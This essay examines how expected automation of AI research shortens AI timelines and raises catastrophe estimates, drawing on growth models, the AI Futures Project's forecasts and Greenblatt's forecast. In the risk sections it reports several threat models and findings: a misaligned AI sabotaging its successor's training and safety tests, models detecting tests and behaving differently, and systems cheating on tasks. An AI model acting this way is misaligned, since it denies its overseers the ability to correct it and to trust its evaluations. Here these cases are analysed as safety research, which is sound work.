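# Expected Automation of AI Research as a Common Source of Short Timelines and High Risk Estimates

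## What automating AI research means and how one belief can move two forecasts

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, the work that produces better AI systems. It ranges from a program that finishes a researcher's line of code to a laboratory with no human involvement. Two kinds of forecast depend on it. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level of capability, for instance an even chance by 2035 of a system that can do any desk job. People call a timeline short when most of the probability falls within the next few years. A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a loss about as severe and permanent.

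Many people who hold short timelines also give high estimates of catastrophic risk. A single belief that affects both estimates would explain this, and the expectation that AI will take over AI research is a good candidate. Surveys can show whether the two estimates are correlated, but not how the belief would affect them. To explain that, we need to start with what AI researchers do each day.

### The work and how much of it AI does

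Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same data if it saw the easy examples first. She writes code to sort the examples and tries the idea on a small model, because large ones use more of the scarce chips. She watches the run for crashes and compares the result with the old method. If the improvement holds for models of several sizes, she argues for including the change in the next big training run, which takes months and produces a new model. Afterward, colleagues test how well the model codes, whether it gives dangerous help, and whether it deceives its users.

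*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including coding and data collection), running them, and analysing the results. It covers both safety research and research that makes models more capable, and automation might speed up either. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas and allocate computing power, while research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing and build datasets. AI systems have advanced furthest in the engineers' work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write in the company's *When AI builds itself*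 (June 2026) that AI systems still fall short in judging which problems to take on, which results to trust and when to give up an idea.

At the lowest degree of automation, a person does the work and AI helps with parts of it, such as writing a function, making a chart or explaining an error message. At a higher degree, a person sets a goal and judges the outcome, and AI agents (systems that act on a computer over many steps, running code and reading the results) do most of the work in between. At full automation, AI systems also choose the questions, check the answers and decide what to build next.

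Companies have begun to measure how far they have automated AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the six-level scale that Anthropic applies to its own research. At level 3, "AI collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", it does most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Level 5 is full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

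The top level of any such scale differs in kind from those below it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a mathematics model, sets out a scale for experiments. At the third level, AI designs routine experiments and refers major failures and budget changes to people. At the fourth, it plans one experiment after another within the objectives and resource limits it is given. Only at the fifth does it choose the research questions. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research add that full automation requires authority as well as ability, with AI agents doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions without a person in between. A company could have a system capable of all this and still require human approval, so whether AI research will be automated depends partly on what companies choose.

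The speed-up, meaning how much faster AI progress runs because AI is helping, is a separate quantity. It is usually smaller than the factor by which one employee's work quickens. Suppose a project takes ten working days, four for writing code and six for waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI system writes the code instantly, the project still takes six days, a speed-up of about 1.7. The waiting is a bottleneck, an input or step that limits progress however much research labour is added. Favaro and Clark report that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude produced much more code. Anyone comparing claims about acceleration has to check which quantity each claim refers to. The online essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, for example, rates AI systems by how much they speed up research labour and deliberately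 leaves out the overall pace of progress.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of what full automation would lead to is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, Good added, so long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the same explosion would lead either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it.

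The present-day version of the argument starts from a weaker assumption, that a system need not beat people at everything if it is good enough at AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect that AI will take over this work before most other kinds. The work is almost entirely digital, much of it has clear measures of success, AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it, and whoever automates it first gains an edge over rivals. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems.

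Loops of this kind are not new. Better chips have long run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. In their view, AI may differ because the product does a larger share of the work of making its successor, and because improvements feed back into research faster. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas factories usually take years to produce better hardware. This is why attention has turned to a software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, with computing hardware roughly fixed. It requires self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. Whether the loop could achieve that depends on whether each improvement helps research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next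 one, a balance that economists include in growth models.

### When it starts and how fast it goes

Imagine two forecasters who both expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2032, but one expects AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2033 and the other not before 2045. They disagree about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A third forecaster might expect AI to match the best researchers in 2045 and go far beyond them within a year.

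Chan, Winter and colleagues give both a date and a speed. They report that, under some tentative extrapolations of recent trends, AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if research effort kept yielding returns as it has in the past and no other bottleneck appeared. Either figure could be badly wrong even if the other were right.

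A belief in research automation can shorten both the forecast time until takeoff starts, because partial automation speeds up research beforehand, and the forecast length of the takeoff, because progress compounds afterwards. The effect on a timeline therefore depends heavily on which milestone the question names. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff, but no useful help from AI before it, has strong reason to forecast an earlier date for AI that outperforms people at everything, but not for the first fully automated laboratory.

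### Three routes to the two estimates

Expecting AI to automate AI research most directly affects timelines. If AI does research, more research gets done, and a given capability arrives sooner than it would have with people alone. This does not by itself imply greater danger.

The second route raises risk because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. Chan, Winter and colleagues mean time to steer away from some capabilities, including by international agreement, and to adapt to the rest. Some preparations will not go faster just because AI does. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. On this route, research automation matters only because it brings the date forward. A surge of spending on chips that brought the same systems forward by the same number of years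 would remove just as much preparation time. How much that loss matters depends on what people would have done with the time.

In the third route, automation directly makes the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous, whatever year it happens. Part of the reason is speed. Even a world that had prepared for decades might have only weeks to react between one generation of systems and the next. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, describes the period when the most extreme risks emerge as the one "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". A fast takeoff speeds up that period. It could also give whoever controls the leading system an advantage that existing checks on power cannot contain, a danger that Chan, Winter and colleagues treat separately from loss of control over the AI itself.

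The other part is that AI systems would train their successors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that overseeing AI systems takes an understanding of what they do as well as the power to correct or stop them. Researchers who no longer write the code or run the experiments may lose the close knowledge needed to spot a fault. Pistillo and colleagues consider a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Working inside the company, it could tamper with the next model's training so that the successor shared its goals, and sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The more capable successor could then do the same. Pistillo and colleagues hold that this danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin to appear with today's agents.

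The direct route could also lead to less risk. AI agents leave logs of their work that human employees do not, and a company can monitor software around the clock, which it could not ethically do to employees. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list these among the ways automation might make oversight easier, along with freeing researchers' time for checking. Whether the gains outweigh the losses is an empirical question, and a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe may depend heavily on the answer they expect.

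Someone who comes to doubt that AI research will be automated might move their date for very capable AI from 2030 to 2045. If automation raises the risk of catastrophe only by leaving less time to prepare, this doubt lowers their risk estimate only through the delay. The estimate would barely change if they expected the extra fifteen years to be wasted, and wouldn't change at all if they kept the 2030 date because they expected bigger computers to get there anyway. If automation raises risk directly, the doubt lowers the estimate even when the date stays fixed, because people remain in charge of building each system. A long timeline is then much less reassuring to someone who still expects automated research, only later, because it would still be dangerous if it started in 2045.

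### Two things a sceptic might doubt

Good's argument can fail in two ways. Machines may never do all of the design work, or they may do it without causing the explosion he thought was certain, because each round of improvement yields less than the one before.

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept misunderstanding each other because they pictured the automation of AI research differently. The report describes several of these pictures. In one, named after Amdahl's law (the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to limit the whole), AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot devise new research programmes, so people still limit the pace of progress. In the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that the next advance needs a new contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central even though progress may be very rapid. Neither picture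 includes full automation. In the "fizzle", AI does a growing share of research, but the results are too meagre to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.

Critics often raise doubts about automation and compounding together. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that AI has become strong at coding, where a computer can check the answer, but argues that this doesn't show that models are advancing in the other abilities research requires. Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model, working from their own output, to converge on the same few ideas. This doubt about compounding would remain even if the models could do every task in the laboratory.

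Doubting compounding and doubting full automation affect the estimates differently. Someone who doubts only compounding should expect a slower takeoff and a later date for AI far beyond human ability, but still has reason to worry about AI systems training their successors, since that risk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts full automation expects people to remain somewhere in the process, with some chance of noticing trouble, depending on how much of the reviewing they have handed over. This second sceptic can still expect fast progress. Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, researchers who only set directions can each steer far more work than before, and that this alone implies compounding acceleration. Someone applying Amdahl's law would reply that setting directions then becomes the bottleneck.

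Evidence can also weaken one doubt without affecting the other. A rising share of AI-written code counts against the view that research will resist automation, but has hardly any bearing on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to get. Even when the question is only about automation, people can interpret the same observation differently. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Toner and colleagues describe how someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that better ones would solve the problem.

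## The view that automated research will bring advanced AI sooner

The expected automation of AI research shortens timelines in two stages, first while AI does part of the work and then once it does all of it. The arithmetic is simple in both stages, but the inputs are uncertain enough that choosing different ones can move a forecast by years.

### When AI does part of the work

Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone is six years away at today's pace of progress. If automated research made that pace double smoothly every year, AI companies would make about 1.4 years' worth of progress at today's pace in the first year and about 2.9 in the second. The remaining 1.7 years' worth would take less than five months, because progress would by then be more than four times as fast as today. The companies would reach the milestone in about 2.4 years instead of six.

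Total progress after T years is (2^T − 1) / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69, and this reaches 6 when T is about 2.4. Under this formula, large disagreements about how much progress remains lead to much smaller disagreements about the wait. Someone who thinks that twenty years of progress remain would wait about 3.9 years, only a year and a half longer than someone who thinks six remain. The wait also depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. If the speed doubled every two years instead of every year, six years of progress would take about 3.2 years.

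A speed-up can keep doubling as AI takes over more of a project. If AI did half of the work instantly, the project would take half as long, a speed-up of 2. The speed-up would be 4 if AI did three-quarters and 8 if it did seven-eighths, doubling each time the part left to people halved. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly write that each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research process as AI takes on more of the tasks. But if a quarter of the project consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't hurry, the speed-up never exceeds 4.

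This calculation can count AI's help twice, because the six years may already include some of it. A figure extended from a recent trend includes whatever help AI gave during that trend, and one based on overall judgement may already allow for more help later. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cautions against such double counting in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering). He had always expected progress to speed up as full automation came closer, so his predicted dates already reflected that speed-up.

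### When AI does all of it

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI systems can do all AI research and development, a company could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which alone would make progress much faster than it is today. They add that progress would then keep accelerating if the number of automated researchers grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

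Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce might be. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that a company can generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's day of work. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they put the workforce at between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

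The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for customers. Even if expert-level systems cost a hundred times more to run, the middle figure would be 200,000, far more researchers than any AI company employs. What so many automated researchers would achieve is less certain, because they might duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same chips.

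### The growth model and the returns to research effort

To find out whether the pace would keep rising, Chan, Winter and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is effective research labour from people or AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. Doubling research labour multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling software quality divides it by 2^β.

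While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E rises with A. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E doubles along with A. Other improvements make training more efficient, which lets a company use the same chips to get a more capable researcher instead of more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Under that assumption, E equals A times a constant in both cases, and the growth rate becomes another constant times A^(λ−β).

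Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement raises the growth rate, and slows if λ is smaller, because each improvement lowers it. If the two are equal, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. Economists usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and acceleration requires r above 1.

The ratio r is useful because it can be estimated from past growth. When research labour grows steadily, software quality eventually grows r times as fast. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the inference that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research inputs, the returns to research look strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

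In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made such estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues average the central values and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Reaching ten times today's pace takes about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine gives 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

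If instead λ = 0.7 and β = 1, then r is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the one before, starting from the same 4.5 months.

| | r about 1.4 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 9 years |
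| Pace after nine doublings | 11 times the starting pace | less than a sixth of the starting pace |

Both columns start at today's pace, so they leave out the jump that Eth and Davidson expect when millions of automated researchers start work. Suppose full automation immediately multiplied the pace by ten and r was 0.7. Progress would then slow, returning to today's pace after about eleven doublings. Those doublings would take about a year and a half, compared with four years at today's pace. Someone who is confident that r is below 1 can therefore still expect full automation to bring some milestones forward by years, as long as they expect a large jump at the start.

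The equation also fails when extrapolated far enough. In the left-hand column, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must drop below 1 as software nears physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. The equation also ignores bottlenecks in computing power and data.

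The estimate that research will reach a tenfold pace after about 17 months has a further weakness. It depends on the difference between λ and β, but past growth rates reveal their ratio and provide little evidence about the size of either. If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is also high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research go 2.6 times as fast, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues expect extra researchers to partly duplicate one another's work. The condition for acceleration may hold even if 17 months is far too short an estimate.

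### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. If β stays at 1.01, an r of 1.2 would delay the tenfold pace to about two and a half years after full automation, and an r of 1.9 would bring it forward to about nine months. The uncertainty around each central estimate matters more. Chan, Winter and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies wholly above 1. The evidence favours acceleration over fading but does not rule out fading.

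The strongest reason to think these figures are too high is that they come from years in which companies were buying far more computing power every year, and some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only when a company trains with a great deal of computing power. An estimate that attributes such gains to research labour alone overstates the researchers' contribution, because the gains also depended on computing power. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips hardly grows, so r could be lower in the very situation where the argument depends on its being high.

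Estimates of r may also be too low. Most count only improvements to a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and leave out the gains from refining the model afterwards or giving it better tools. The equation measures the workforce by its effective size, though a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If better AI means better ideas as well as more workers, research labour grows by more than the equation allows. Researchers might also learn to predict from small experiments what will work at large scale, and so need fewer chips.

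Some problems could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measure the number of researchers by counting authors who published in a field. If they draw the field too narrowly, they miss contributors in neighbouring fields, which distorts r unless those fields grew at the same rate. They also measure software quality by training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of running a finished model, which may respond differently to research. Finally, economists have tested this kind of equation where research effort grew by a few per cent a year, which is a poor guide to a workforce that multiplies a hundredfold in months or years.

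Values of r can differ between papers depending on what is counted as research input. Some economists count the money spent on research, including equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens when the chips stay fixed, and this makes their r lower than it would be if every input grew.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

Better AI can help design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of feedback across several research sectors. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and growth continues only if research effort keeps rising. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps increasing, if two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.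 In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

In the earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, software progress fades when the chips stay fixed. If every doubling of software quality also brought in enough revenue for half a doubling of the chips that run AI researchers, research labour would grow as A^1.5 instead of A. The exponent on the growth rate would then rise from 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 to 1.5 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.05, and progress would accelerate, but only barely. The example shows that the loops can combine but not how soon, because it ignores the years it takes to build chip factories.

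Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output, within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn this result if automation advances through the tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation or how strongly they would hold progress back.

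Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for a loop through better chip technology and about 80 per cent for one through the production of more chips. On their own, the chip loops would shorten a forecast less than the software loop because they have to wait for factories.

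### Greenblatt's forecast

Even if this mathematics is right, it gives no date for advanced AI, because the growth model starts at full automation. Forecasters need other evidence for when that will happen. Greenblatt writes in his post that, mostly in February 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a bit below 30. By full automation he means that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5 per cent.

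Part of the reason was that several models released in late 2025 and early 2026 had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. He also expected companies to train with much more computing power in 2026. His most specific evidence was how well AI did on large programming tasks that a computer can easily check. He gave AI agents two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years each. With one or two hours of written guidance from him at the start and occasional reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality.

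Greenblatt attributes the success to a routine that AI agents can repeat until the budget runs out. An agent writes a set of tests, tries to pass them, finds what failed and tries again. It makes mistakes, some of them silly, but the tests catch most of them. An agent that can always notice and repair its errors could in principle work on tasks of any length, so he expects each doubling of the task length AI can handle to come more easily than the last. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about 4 times longer than those in a standard test suite. He now thinks the ratio was about 20.

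Greenblatt doesn't think that this makes AI research easy to automate. Little of the work is cheap to check. Experiments are expensive, and a researcher needs judgement to choose them and interpret the results. When he set agents a hard AI research problem, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. Most of it came from small adjustments, because the agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thought that AI would need at least several more years to match top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments. His probability doubled but stayed under a third, which fits his having seen great progress on one part of the job and much less on another.

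A reader who subtracts one of Greenblatt's median dates from the other would think he expects a takeoff about twice as slow as he does. His median for parity in AI research, meaning that a company would be better off firing its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, is early 2031. His median for AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything is about three and a half years later, but he expects a typical gap of about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking very long, and adding the steps together pushes the later median back by more than the typical gap. He also thinks that early parity goes with a fast takeoff.

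### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes the feedback loop in its computer model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model then tracks AI's research taste, its judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. As AI takes over coding and its taste improves, software progress in the model speeds up and the later milestones arrive sooner.

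The group first estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. But nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace every engineer. In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers.

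The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles engineers' speed (an uplift of 2), that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, would add less than four months. A doubling time of ten months would add 21 months and move the date to early 2030.

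The doubling time has the weakest support of the inputs. One survey of Anthropic staff put the uplift at 1.25, and another about seven months later put it at 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo used a longer one because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model and because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower. The surveys also covered different groups of staff and averaged the answers differently, and all the figures are employees' own guesses.

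In the full model, unlike this straight extrapolation, AI takes over coding tasks gradually at first and then faster, and its growing help speeds up software progress. The August version also simulates the training run that a company needs before an improvement in its methods shows up in a working model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. The AI Futures Project says Lifland moved his date for the Automated Coder later to allow for model errors and data shortages, but sped up his takeoff because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent. He also set a six-month minimum on his simulated takeoffs with 25 per cent probability, in case the real process has delays that the model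 omits.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, while Halstead, publishing his first, gave January 2029. The ranges around these dates are wide. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. From August, the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown.

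In November METR estimated that AI had already sped up AI progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of METR's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Greenblatt's spring forecast predates this evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving itself), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only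 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The group reached its new dates by several methods, and only some of them include any further acceleration.

| Method | Further acceleration from automation? | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of staff-reported labour uplift | No | Mid-2028 |
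| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | No | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 |

These dates help show how much a forecast depends on the loop. Three of the four methods assume that automation will add nothing more to the pace, and still give dates no later than mid-2028. Someone who accepted the recent trend but doubted that progress would speed up further might move the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher by several months or a year, not decades. They would have to change the forecast beyond that point much more, because Lifland and colleagues base it on the full model, which includes automation. But AI may already have contributed to the recent trend. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and someone who thinks AI has contributed nothing would need another explanation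 for the faster pace and a view on whether that cause will last.

Trend-based forecasts could also give short timelines before anyone had measured such a speed-up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gave a median of three years to AI with broadly human abilities, based on the growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete. It predicted that, if the trend held, AI would speed up companies' research about twofold only in early 2028, and that task length would grow faster than the trend from then on. In that forecast, automated research affects how quickly AI passes human level but contributes little to most of the progress up to that point.

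Lifland and colleagues published their November update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions. They had several possible explanations for the earlier model's error but no firm conclusion about which was right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also reports that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030 until METR's estimate appeared.

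## The view that automated research makes catastrophe more likely

Someone could expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect things to go well. People who think automated research makes catastrophe more likely give four main reasons: society would have less time to prepare, people would lose track of how AI systems work, AI systems would shape their own successors, and whoever led the field could gain power that nobody else could check. A later date for advanced AI would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

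### Less time to prepare

Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI could speed up some dangers more than the defences against them, and they give viruses and vaccines as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile group would need five years to design a dangerous virus, and that a government would need two years to build the factories and clinics for a rapid vaccination campaign. If both start today, the government finishes three years before the group. If AI makes design work ten times as fast, the group needs only six months, but the factories and clinics still take two years, so the group finishes eighteen months before the government. AI might design a vaccine within weeks, but that would help little until the country could make and deliver it.

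The result would change if much of the attacker's work were physical too. If three of the five years are laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the group needs a little over three years, and the government still finishes first. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept a general version of this point, writing that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

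They expect that attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI, though slow human organisations might still hold defenders back. There is already some evidence of this. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark report that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. Defenders then had more trouble fixing the flaws than finding them.

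Political and administrative work follows fixed schedules that AI can't easily change. Favaro and Clark note that no amount of intelligence makes it possible to hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. If research became ten times faster, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, which is shorter than the time between many regular checks.

| Regular check | Times per year's worth of progress, at today's pace | Times per year's worth of progress, at ten times today's pace | Progress between checks at the faster pace, in today's terms |
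|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly safety review | 52 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Monthly committee | 12 | 1 | 10 months |
| Quarterly board meeting | 4 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Annual budget | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

New safeguards could take longer still. Clymer, Duan and colleagues write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, though they don't explain how they got that figure. If it is right, a company that started preparing only once research had reached the tenfold pace would see about twenty years' worth of progress before it finished.

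These counts may overstate the problem. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and unless developers find ways around this, it would slow AI progress and give reviewers more time. If the pace only doubled, a year's worth of progress would take six months, enough for 26 weekly reviews and two board meetings. Governments can also agree on rules before they need them. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period, which would tie the pace of AI to the pace of review.

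A similar mismatch could arise within AI research. Lermen (2026) argues in the position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. An automated researcher trying to improve a model's coding can run the code to see whether it works. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model would deceive people or seek power, and some of the ideas involved are hard to define.

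Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, which Lermen cites, the model mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29 per cent. A model may therefore score well on a safety test by behaving in ways it wouldn't elsewhere.

Suppose a company needs three more years of capability work to build a certain system and three more years of safety work to build it safely. If automation made the capability work ten times as fast and the safety work three times as fast, the company could build the system in under four months but would need a year to finish the safety work. This gap would be dangerous only if the company built the system before the safety work was done.

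Lermen probably overstates the contrast. Current systems sometimes cheat on tasks, so capability scores can mislead too, and Ryan Greenblatt found that little AI research is easy to check. Some safety work does have benchmarks, and AI companies already use agents for parts of it. Safety research could still fall behind if automation speeds it up even slightly less than capabilities research.

Society could have too little time to prepare because advanced AI arrives early or because takeoff is fast. Early arrival is the second of the three routes from research automation to short timelines and high risk estimates, and fast takeoff is part of the third. A later arrival would give society more time before the first systems appear, but it wouldn't slow takeoff. Either problem could occur without AI systems acting independently, because people could direct every step of the research and still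 move too fast for the rest of society to prepare.

### People losing track of the research

Fast research would also be hard for the people in charge to follow. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, could cover about 86 million words a day. If a word counts as one token, the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen also assumes that the number of agents would grow with the world's computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, so the ratio would reach about a million within four years.

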